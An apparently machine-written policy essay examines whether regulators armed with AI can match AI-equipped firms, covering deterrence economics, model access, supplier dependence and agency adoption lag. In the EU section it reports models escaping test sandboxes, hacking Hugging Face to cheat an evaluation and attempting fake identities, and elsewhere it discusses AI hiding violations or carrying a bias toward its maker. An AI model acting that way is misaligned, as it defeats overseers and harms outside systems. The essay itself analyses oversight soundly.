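# Whether regulators armed with equally capable AI can restore effective oversight

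## The proposal to answer AI with AI, and what it assumes

Governments enforce rules on companies by inspecting them, investigating suspicious conduct and penalising the violations they can prove. Tax authorities audit returns, and securities agencies look for insider trading. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained similar powers over AI companies on 2 August 2026, allowing it to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. This work depends on officials who can read records, notice inconsistencies and argue a case. A company that uses AI for this kind of work may be able to plan and conceal a violation with far more skilled labour than its regulators have. One remedy is to let regulators use equally capable AI to audit, investigate and sue.

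Obedient AI here means AI that reliably does what the person or organisation directing it wants, whether or not that is lawful or good. That person or organisation is its principal. A regulator is any public body with legal power to inspect, investigate and sanction, including tax authorities and benefit agencies. Oversight is effective when enforcement is likely enough, and its consequences severe enough, that breaking the rule is not worthwhile for the powerful as well as the weak.

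The proposal responds to a problem that would remain even if engineers learned to build AI that does exactly what its principal wants. If a company's managers cared about results and little about the law, their AI could find illegal ways to get those results and hide them better than employees could. A bookkeeper asked to falsify accounts also has a reason to refuse or report the request, because complying could mean prison. An AI has no such personal stake unless somebody builds one in. The managers would do best to supervise it loosely and ask few questions, because investigators would then struggle to trace the violation back to them.

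One way to close the gap is to build AI that refuses to break the law even for its principal. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have developed this idea as "law-following AI", and Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, places it within a wider research field he calls legal alignment. The proposal to answer AI with AI leaves the AI obedient and aims to constrain the principal instead. Under this proposal, if criminals or companies have powerful AI, the police and the courts should have it too.

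One argument for using AI to enforce the law is that societies already bind people and organisations through enforcement, and an owner who is liable for what an obedient AI does has a strong reason to instruct it to stay within the law. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will follow every law, and many laws depend on standards such as reasonableness that a judge or jury settles only afterwards. Investigators could use AI to examine actions and infer motives better than human detectives do. The suspect's own AI might also be easier to examine than a human suspect, because it could have fewer rights and its designers could make it more transparent. Even with law-following AI, enforcement would still be needed, because a principal whose AI refuses an illegal order can look for one that will comply.

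Critics object that police and courts mostly act after the harm, and some harms are beyond repair. The usual reply is that the prospect of punishment deters people beforehand. That is a fair reply for tax fraud or price-fixing, but a much weaker one for a principal who expects the violation itself to put them out of the law's reach, for instance by giving them weapons that no police force could overcome.

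A second worry concerns human review of the AI's work. If people must confirm each finding, an AI on the company's side could learn how much they can review and generate more work than that. If they stop confirming findings, officials end up punishing people based on conclusions they have not examined. Making the AI obey the regulator does not solve this problem, because an obedient AI can still be mistaken.

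AI may discover new ways to hide violations. Defenders of the proposal reply that the police will also have AI and can discover new ways to find them, much as the two sides do today. This reply shows that the contest would continue, but not who would be ahead. That depends partly on search asymmetry, which is any difference between the effort needed to commit or hide a violation and the effort needed to find it.

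Much of the disagreement is about what a regulator would gain from having the same AI as the companies it regulates. Tool parity means that the regulator and the regulated party have equally capable AI. Power parity means that the regulator can in practice make the regulated party comply. Effective oversight requires something much closer to power parity than the tool parity the proposal offers. A regulator could run the same model as a company and still lack the right to see the company's records, the money for a long lawsuit or the political backing to impose a large fine. An inspector with poor software and a legal right to seize the books may get further than one with excellent software and no such right.

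### When breaking a rule pays

The standard account of what enforcement has to achieve comes from the economist Gary Becker. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he traced it to a day in the 1960s when he was late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the chance and size of a parking fine against the price of a car park, and left his car illegally on the street. He then reflected that the city had probably set its inspections and fines by guessing at calculations like his.

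The formal version, which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, had first published in 1968, supposes that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, p for the probability of conviction and U for the value the offender places on a given sum. The expected value of the offence is then

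EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, and who counts as gain only what the violation adds to lawful profit, breaking the rule pays when the gain is greater than p × f. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) calculated that a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

In this theory, AI matters because it could lower the cost of raising p. Becker noted that improvements in technology, such as fingerprinting, wiretapping, computer control and lie detection, make it cheaper to catch and convict offenders. Stigler held that expense is the decisive reason societies forgo complete enforcement; with enough policemen, they could identify almost every speeding car. If AI made investigative labour very cheap, expense would be a much weaker reason. Kolt similarly argues that enforcement is partial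 today because human officials have limited attention, and that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could allow "perfect enforcement" of even minor rules. He sees this as more of a danger than a promise, partly because of the power it would give to whoever controls the agents.

Raising the fine can make up for a low p, but only within limits. For an offender indifferent to risk, doubling f offsets halving p, and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. But legislatures usually cap fines, and punishments have to rise with the offence, as Stigler argued, or they stop discouraging the worst conduct. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. A cap creates the same problem for the most serious violations. Once a violation draws the maximum fine, making it worse adds nothing to the fine, so any further deterrence has to come from p or from another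 kind of sanction.

Research on crime and punishment also suggests that the likelihood of being caught (p) matters more than the severity of the punishment (f). The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a review of the evidence on deterrence (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). He cites a study of Florida offenders which found that when they turned 18 and faced the adult courts' heavier sentences, their offending fell by too little to distinguish from chance. All this favours a technology whose main promise is better detection.

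But Nagin argues that even near-certain discovery deters only if it leads to a consequence the offender dislikes. He bases this on a randomised trial on the payment of court-ordered fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. His evidence also concerns individuals, mostly people at risk of committing ordinary crimes, and it is unclear how far it applies to a corporation with a legal department. A corporation might well resemble Becker's calculating offender more than those individuals do.

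### The enforcement chain

The probability p depends on several separate events. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, starting with the probability of apprehension, then of conviction given apprehension, and so on. When a regulator faces a company, this series is the enforcement chain, in which the regulator must detect the violation, decide to act on it, prove it, and have its decision survive an appeal. The company avoids the sanction if any step fails.

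Under *Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. Suppose the regulator has a 0.5 probability of detecting an infringement, a 0.5 probability of deciding to act on it, and a 0.5 probability of proving its case and winning any appeal. The probability of all three is 0.125, so the expected fine is €375 million, an eighth of the maximum. These probabilities are invented, but varying them shows how the expected fine depends on each step.

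| Detection | Decision to act | Survival in court | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | €375 million |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | €750 million |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | €1,029 million |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | €37.5 million |

Perfect detection by the regulator's AI would only double the expected fine, so a violation worth €1 billion to the firm would still be profitable. Raising all three probabilities modestly, to 0.7, would just about make it unprofitable. The bottom row is the best case for the proposal. If officials now catch one violation in twenty, perfect detection would multiply the expected fine by twenty, making violations worth a few hundred million euros unprofitable. Even then, the expected fine would be only €750 million, because the later steps would still limit it.

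The steps affect one another. Clear evidence makes officials more willing to act and judges more willing to uphold their decisions. But if AI produces ten times as many findings for the same number of lawyers, the regulator will act on a smaller share of them. The firm can also use its AI in the later steps, to draft defences and appeals. Delay alone is worth money to the firm because, as Nagin observes, it is always advantageous to put off paying a fine.

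A firm can also lose more than the fine. The Commission's power to restrict access to a model could cost a provider far more than 3 percent of a year's turnover. Nagin adds that an arrest may damage a person's reputation whatever the court later decides, and news of an investigation might do the same to a company. For a firm that depends on its reputation or on access to the European market, €375 million is probably too low. The multiplication still applies to the larger sum, except to any damage the firm suffers as soon as the investigation becomes public.

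### Six premises

The claim that equally capable AI would restore effective oversight therefore rests on six premises, not just on the quality of the AI. A serious failure in any one can undo success in the others.

1. The regulator can obtain AI as capable as the firm's. The most capable models in existence at a given time, known as frontier models, come from a handful of companies. The regulator may have to buy from a company that it supervises, and a developer may keep its best model for its own use.

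2. The regulator can put that AI to use in time. The relevant delay is the adoption lag, the time between an AI capability being in use at leading firms and being in routine use at a public agency. A regulator with last year's AI does not have tool parity if capability has moved on since.

3. The regulator can find violations with it. This depends on search asymmetry and on who holds the evidence. It also depends on false positives, lawful acts or people that the regulator wrongly flags as violations. Stigler pointed out that an agency could easily catch most of the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged, and that convicting the innocent weakens deterrence, because staying within the law then protects people less.

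4. The regulator can turn its findings into lawful sanctions. Administrative law governs how public agencies may make rules, investigate, decide and punish, and a correct finding can still fail if the agency reached it in a way that the law does not allow.

5. The regulator can prevail against the firm. Here tool parity and power parity come apart most plainly, since a firm may be able to outspend the agency, outlast it or put political pressure on it.

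6. The regulator will aim at those who most need watching. Stigler held that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate, and an agency that has to show results may prefer many easy cases against people who cannot fight back to one hard case against a company that can. Control of the AI matters too. Kolt warns that the companies that develop AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and leave others alone, to suit their own business interests.

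## Whether a regulator can obtain AI as capable as a firm's

What an organisation can do with AI depends on the model, the computing power to run copies of it, the data those copies can read, and the staff and systems that direct them and use the results. To have AI as capable as a firm's, a regulator would need to roughly match the firm in all four.

A regulator with the same model as a firm can still be far less capable if it has less computing power. Suppose the firm runs 10,000 copies of the model and the regulator runs 100, and a copy takes a day either to arrange a complicated transaction or to check one. The firm completes 10,000 transactions a day and the regulator checks 100 of them. If one of the 10,000 is illegal and the regulator picks at random, it has a 1 percent chance of checking that one. If the regulator has to watch fifty such firms, it has two copies for each, and the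 chance falls to 0.02 percent.

A regulator can sometimes check a firm's work with fewer copies of the model than the firm runs. If checking a transaction took a hundredth of the effort of arranging it, 100 copies could check everything a firm did with 10,000. An employee could also tip off the regulator about where to look. But if checking is about as hard as arranging, having the same model does not make up for having a hundredth as many copies. A large state could pay for 10,000 copies, although an agency can spend only what its legislature gives it.

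Data and staff are harder to buy. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes US federal agencies with sensitive information, inconsistent rules for managing it, many undigitised records and too few technical staff. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, though that is only a rough guide to who has the skills. A regulator may have some data that a firm lacks, such as the tax returns of the firm's competitors, but the regulator's AI can use them only if they are in a form it can read.

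### Released and internal models

For most regulated firms, the model itself is probably the easiest part for a regulator to match. A bank or a supermarket chain buys frontier models from AI developers rather than training them, and its regulator can usually buy from the same developers. The developers themselves are harder to match because their best models may not be for sale.

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely, and some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic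 responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company denied the gap in its response. There is also public evidence of the gap. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

The gap may have been narrower a few months earlier. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as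 Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while initially limiting its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

A developer may get more out of the same underlying model than an outside customer can. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Developers can also let a model read and change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

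### When the regulated firm makes the AI

A regulator of AI developers might therefore need help from the company it supervises. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence considers an extreme version of this problem. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another, which matters little while progress is steady. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would amount to much more progress.

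Suppose one developer is three months ahead. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, its models are about 19 percent more capable than its rivals'. If capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. At some point no other AI might be good enough to check the leader's, and the state might have to, in the words of the Planned Obsolescence essay, "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the police and the army would be using tools that obeyed the company rather than the state. If the company kept the AI to itself, the state would have nothing comparable.

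This depends on a fast feedback loop and on one company staying ahead, and neither is certain. While the leading developers are close, a regulator can audit one with a rival's model. The rival would probably welcome a fine against its competitor, but less so a strict reading of a rule that applies to them both. Keeping several developers level also tightens the race, which leaves each of them less time for safety work.

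### What access governments have

Governments can examine some frontier models before public release. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that these allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release, and that the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre has similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had renegotiated them.

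Britain's AI Security Institute also tests these companies' models. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme. Security officials use classified tests to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the government asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The White House finalised its testing framework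 in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

All of this access is for testing a model, which is very different from using it for enforcement. Testers want to find out what the model can do and whether it is dangerous, while investigators need to run many copies of it for months on confidential records about other people. Thirty days might be enough for officials to learn how well a model finds security flaws, but not to examine a bank's accounts with it. The testing bodies are not set up for investigations either. The US centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

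For everyday use, agencies mostly depend on commercial models or government versions of them. US defence users have had Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That August, Anthropic agreed to offer it to all three branches of government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

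The same order contains perhaps the best evidence for the first premise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity and gave government partners access. The order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. So a public agency can sometimes get a very strong model early, at least when the developer wants it to.

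Developers have few legal duties to share models they use only internally. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, new laws in California and New York required developers to send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test results. The EU's AI Act seemed to cover models a company uses internally, but it required a detailed report only when the company placed a model on the market. A proposed US federal law would have let officials request a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. But officials would have had to know which company to ask, and the bill's penalties applied only to models released outside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data in real time.

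### Depending on a supplier

An agency that buys a good model still depends on the company that sells it. The supplier can set terms of use, stop providing the service or shape how the model behaves. All three came up in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier.

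The department objected to a private company having a veto over lawful military decisions. A senior official also wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it. Any agency could reasonably share this worry, whatever one thinks of the two restrictions.

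On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. In August Rita Lin, the district judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the defence department had acted reasonably because an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's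 Case Next?*, 2026).

A civilian regulator is unlikely to want autonomous weapons, but it might well be limited by a term like the one on surveillance. A tax authority that wanted AI to read every citizen's bank transactions would have to ask whether its supplier counted that as mass surveillance. In the defence case, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

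The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems, which should reassure agencies with the same arrangement. An agency that uses a model through the supplier's own online service has less protection. Even an agency with its own copy needs the supplier for the next model, because its copy will not improve.

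In this case the government cut off its own agencies. Within about a week the Securities and Exchange Commission had told staff to remove Claude, the Treasury had made it unavailable, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prohibited its use. The cause was a dispute between Claude's supplier and another part of the government, and it had nothing to do with securities, taxes or nuclear safety. Better contract terms with the supplier would not remove the risk of losing a tool this way.

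A supplier can also limit a regulator's AI without meaning to hinder the regulator. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A fraud investigator who asks how someone might hide money could have the same problem.

Deliberate shaping of a model would be harder to notice. Vaintrob warns that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, and that officials might rely on systems built to subtly advance somebody else's agenda. There was no evidence that Anthropic had done this, and the defence department tests each new model before using it. But a regulator of AI developers would have to check whether the model is more lenient toward the company that made it, and that company would know far more than the regulator about how to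 hide such a bias.

### Ways around the supplier

One alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it. Nobody can take back a copy that an agency has already downloaded, and the agency can keep its investigations on its own machines. However, the agency has to pay for those machines, and the developer has still shaped the model in training. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. They may still be good enough for auditing a retailer, but an AI developer's internal models would be even further ahead, and the gap would grow if progress sped up.

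Competition between suppliers is a better remedy for the kind of trouble the defence department had with Anthropic. Hours after the two split, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The department could refuse one company's terms without giving up frontier AI. Competition helps much less if all the leading developers keep their best models internal, because no rival would then sell an equivalent.

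A state could also build its own model. It would then not depend on an outside supplier, and its regulators could use the strongest version. But it would need computing power and researchers on the scale of the leading developers for each new generation of models. Governments that struggle to hire people who can use AI would probably find it even harder to hire people who can build it.

The remaining option is requisition. Before the break, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the two restrictions. The department blacklisted Anthropic instead, so the threat is little evidence of whether requisition would work. A securities regulator that wanted a better tool for auditing banks would have a much weaker case that national defence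 required it.

Of these routes, only requisition could in principle give the government access to a developer's internal models. But the government would first have to know what to ask for, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

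## Why public agencies adopt AI late, and what a delay costs

The second premise is that a regulator able to buy a frontier model can also put it to use before the firms it supervises move on to something better. Governments have usually been slow to adopt new technology, mostly for reasons that predate AI. Several of those reasons are rules that protect public money or confidential records, so an agency cannot simply drop them.

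### From a decision to a working tool

Suppose a US agency wants to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to check company filings for signs of fraud. It first needs the money, and US agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year starts, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Officials therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do, and what it will cost, long before they can spend anything on it. The study, by a Washington think tank, draws on agencies' own lists of AI projects, federal job listings and interviews with technologists from eight agencies.

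Agencies can sometimes get money faster through the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology and has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But applicants have to submit detailed multi-year plans and usually have to repay the award from later savings or budgets. Congress also let the fund's authorisation lapse for two months before renewing it.

Next the agency has to buy the system and show it is secure. A cloud service goes through a federal approval process called FedRAMP, and the agency has to authorise its own system after a security assessment. A major change typically requires another assessment. These rules suited software that changed slowly, but an AI company may replace its model several times a year. If the agency wants to survey the public about the tool, it may also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six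 to nine months. The government has begun to simplify FedRAMP, but the other requirements remain.

A slow start does less lasting harm than slow updates. An agency that starts late catches up once it begins, provided its contract and authorisation let it switch to each new model on the day of release. If every new model needs a six-month assessment, the agency will always be at least six months behind. The budget cycle mostly delays the start, because money set aside for an AI service can buy a better model than the one officials had in mind when they requested the funds.

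The model then has to read the agency's records, which may sit in old systems that cannot exchange data. The best commercial models mostly run in the cloud, yet *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 46 percent of the financial regulators surveyed used no cloud infrastructure. In the same report, World Bank staff describe authorities in poorer countries that were trying to fit AI into outdated systems. Several had decided to fix their basic technology and data first.

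Agencies need people with AI skills to do this work, but few federal job listings mention them. Brookings identified more than 56,000 technical listings since 2016, and just over 1,600 of them, or just under 3 percent, mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8 percent in 2024, when the Biden administration was recruiting AI specialists. Since the start of 2025, the government has posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Listings are a rough measure of the government's AI skills, since one listing can fill several posts and an experienced auditor can learn to use AI without a new job title.

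Federal agencies pay technologists relatively little, offer limited promotion and hire slowly, especially for posts that need a security clearance. New recruits are also easier to dismiss during their probation, which can last up to three years. The workforce cuts of early 2025 may therefore have removed many of the people agencies had just hired to bring in AI, although Brookings could not establish how many left. The US tax agency is among the agencies that have lost AI staff.

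An agency with the money, the approvals and the staff may still hesitate. Vaintrob points out that officials gain little from saving money or improving a service, so they have little reason to risk trying something new. Technologists who had turned pilots into larger projects told Brookings that it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Some of this caution is sensible in a regulator, because trying out a bad AI tool for finding fraud may lead it to accuse innocent people, which is worse than the lost sales a shop risks when it tries out a bad tool for writing advertisements.

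Agencies often rely on contractors, who did some or all of the work on 63 percent of the roughly 1,600 federal AI projects whose developers are known. Agencies' own staff and contractors have roughly equal shares of the projects not yet in use, but contractors worked on 72 percent of those in full use. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, so that newer projects are more often in-house, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to get them working at scale. If the second explanation is right, a regulator depends on outsiders to install the model as well as to supply it. It also needs skilled staff of its own to judge whether the contractor has done the job well.

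### How far behind agencies are

Federal agencies are adopting AI quickly by their own past standards. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, up 69 percent in a year and about five times the total for 2023. But 76 percent of these uses were at the 13 largest agencies, each with more than 15,000 employees. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies five. Many specialist regulators have far fewer than 15,000 employees, so the total is a poor guide to their use of AI. Of the projects whose stage agencies disclosed, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet deployed.

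Counting uses is also an unreliable way to measure adoption. Agencies report their own figures, and some listed ordinary statistical software as AI or listed the same tool several times. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report. Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting instructions. A chatbot that drafts emails also counts the same as a system that reads every suspicious transaction at a bank.

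The Cambridge survey allows a more direct comparison because it asked similar questions of regulators and the kind of firms they supervise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 130 central banks and other financial authorities responded, along with 352 financial firms. Forty percent of the firms and 20 percent of the regulators placed themselves in the two most advanced stages of adoption, "scaling" and "transforming". Fourteen percent of the firms and 2 percent of the regulators placed themselves in the higher of the two.

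The size of the gap depends on which firms and regulators one compares. More than half of the firms were fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services), which adopt AI faster than banks and insurers. Only 30 percent of the traditional institutions were in the two advanced stages. A country's wealth affects the gap more than the type of firm does, as separate results for richer and poorer countries show.

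| Share in an advanced stage of AI adoption | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 40% | 20% |
| Advanced economies | 51% | 33% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 32% | 10% |

In advanced economies, firms were about one and a half times as likely as regulators to be at an advanced stage of AI adoption, and in poorer ones about three times as likely. The sample included only two regulators operating in North America, so it provides almost no evidence about the United States. Participation was voluntary, which probably attracted organisations with more interest in AI, and respondents rated their own progress. The answers are also about a year old.

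The survey found a wider gap for the newest kind of AI. Among firms, 71 percent were at least piloting generative AI, which produces text, code or images, compared with 52 percent of regulators. For agents, the figures were 52 and 28 percent. Few regulators had made much progress in using AI for enforcement. The most common enforcement use was monitoring markets for misconduct. Of the regulators with that responsibility, 31 percent were piloting or using AI for it, but only 9 percent had fully deployed it. For collecting evidence, the full deployment rate was 6 percent.

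None of these figures gives the adoption lag in months. A regulator still running pilots might be six months or three years behind the firms it supervises. Any estimate of the harm from this lag therefore has to cover a range of assumed lengths.

### What a lag costs

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If an agency's AI is L months behind a firm's, the firm's AI can handle tasks longer by a factor of

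2^(L / 3.6).

An eighteen-month delay, the lead time of the US budget, puts an agency five doublings behind, or a factor of 32. This factor depends heavily on the pace of progress, so the table also gives the factors for half that pace.

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.2 |
| 18 months | 32 | 5.7 |

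For a regulator of AI developers, the lag starts before a model goes on sale, because the developer may have been using it internally for months.

Being able to handle tasks 32 times as long does not make the firm's AI 32 times as useful. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and AI may be improving at a different rate in accounting or law. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough to suggest where to look but far too unreliable to support a formal accusation. For a job that takes a person two hours, such as checking an invoice, an AI that can handle two-day tasks may do no better than one that can handle half-day tasks, so an old model can go on catching simple fraud for years. The lag matters most where the firm uses its newer model to do something that the regulator's model cannot follow.

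Vaintrob argues that the gap between government and the private sector will widen by default. The old obstacles will persist, while competition forces companies to adopt AI and the most advanced companies get early access to new models. Companies that use AI well also earn money and gain experience, which make further adoption easier. AI agents may also be harder to fit into government than chatbots were, which is consistent with the wider gap for agents in the Cambridge survey.

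Her last reason is that if AI improves faster than linearly, a constant lag produces a growing gap. Suppose a firm's AI can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, and an agency is a year behind with AI that can do two-hour tasks. At METR's pace, a year later the firm's AI can do 200-hour tasks and the agency's can do 20-hour tasks. The difference has grown from 18 hours to 180, although the firm's AI can handle tasks ten times as long in both years. Whether the agency is worse off depends on what it needs to do. If a full audit takes 20 hours, the agency can now do one, but if the firm has found a way to hide violations that takes 100 hours to unravel, the agency is worse off than before.

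Vaintrob accepts that the gap might not widen, because governments could make AI adoption a top priority or take more direct control of AI development, or progress could stall. US agencies have reported many more uses of AI since she wrote in April 2025. But companies have been adopting it too, and the Cambridge survey covers a single period, so neither the agencies' reports nor the survey shows whether the gap has grown.

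Governments might respond to a widening gap by rushing to adopt AI, which Vaintrob also considers dangerous. After a crisis or an obvious failure, agencies might skip security checks and testing, and they would have no time to develop their own tools or expertise. By then fewer companies might be selling frontier AI, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. The systems would also be more capable, so their failures could do more damage. A regulator that had used too little AI might then come to depend on AI it couldn't check.

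Vaintrob would rather see agencies start early and expand gradually, although she worries that this too could make officials complacent. There is already some evidence that agencies are using AI before they finish documenting it. The US government requires agencies to describe the safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. In 2025, more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of this information, according to Brookings. Agencies may have had the safeguards and failed to report them, but outsiders had no way to tell.

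### The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

Keeping up with AI is especially hard for the European Commission's AI Office because it supervises the companies that make AI. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers described earlier. Those powers also let it demand documents and request access to frontier models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people.

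It already had a serious case to deal with. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic's agents had also escaped tests and entered outside organisations' systems. These models were not obedient in the sense used here, since nobody had told them to attack anyone. But the case still shows how quickly a new AI regulator can act against frontier developers.

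The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

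These channels suit a small team because other people can do some of the looking. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary, predicted that enforcement would be selective and depend on complaints while the office had so few officials. It reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030. By October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

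That month the office was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the office could open formal proceedings in December, although the decision might slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

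Five or six months from an incident to a formal investigation is slow compared with the pace of AI development, though not for a legal process, especially when the regulator had no enforcement powers until August. At the rate METR found, the length of task that AI can do would have grown about 2.6-fold in five months, and the companies would probably have moved on to newer models. Any ruling about their containment methods would come even later.

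Better AI might not have shortened this timetable much. The companies disclosed the escapes, so the office did not have to discover them. AI could have helped the office read the replies and evaluate the models, but officials still had to decide whether the law allowed a case and whether to bring one.

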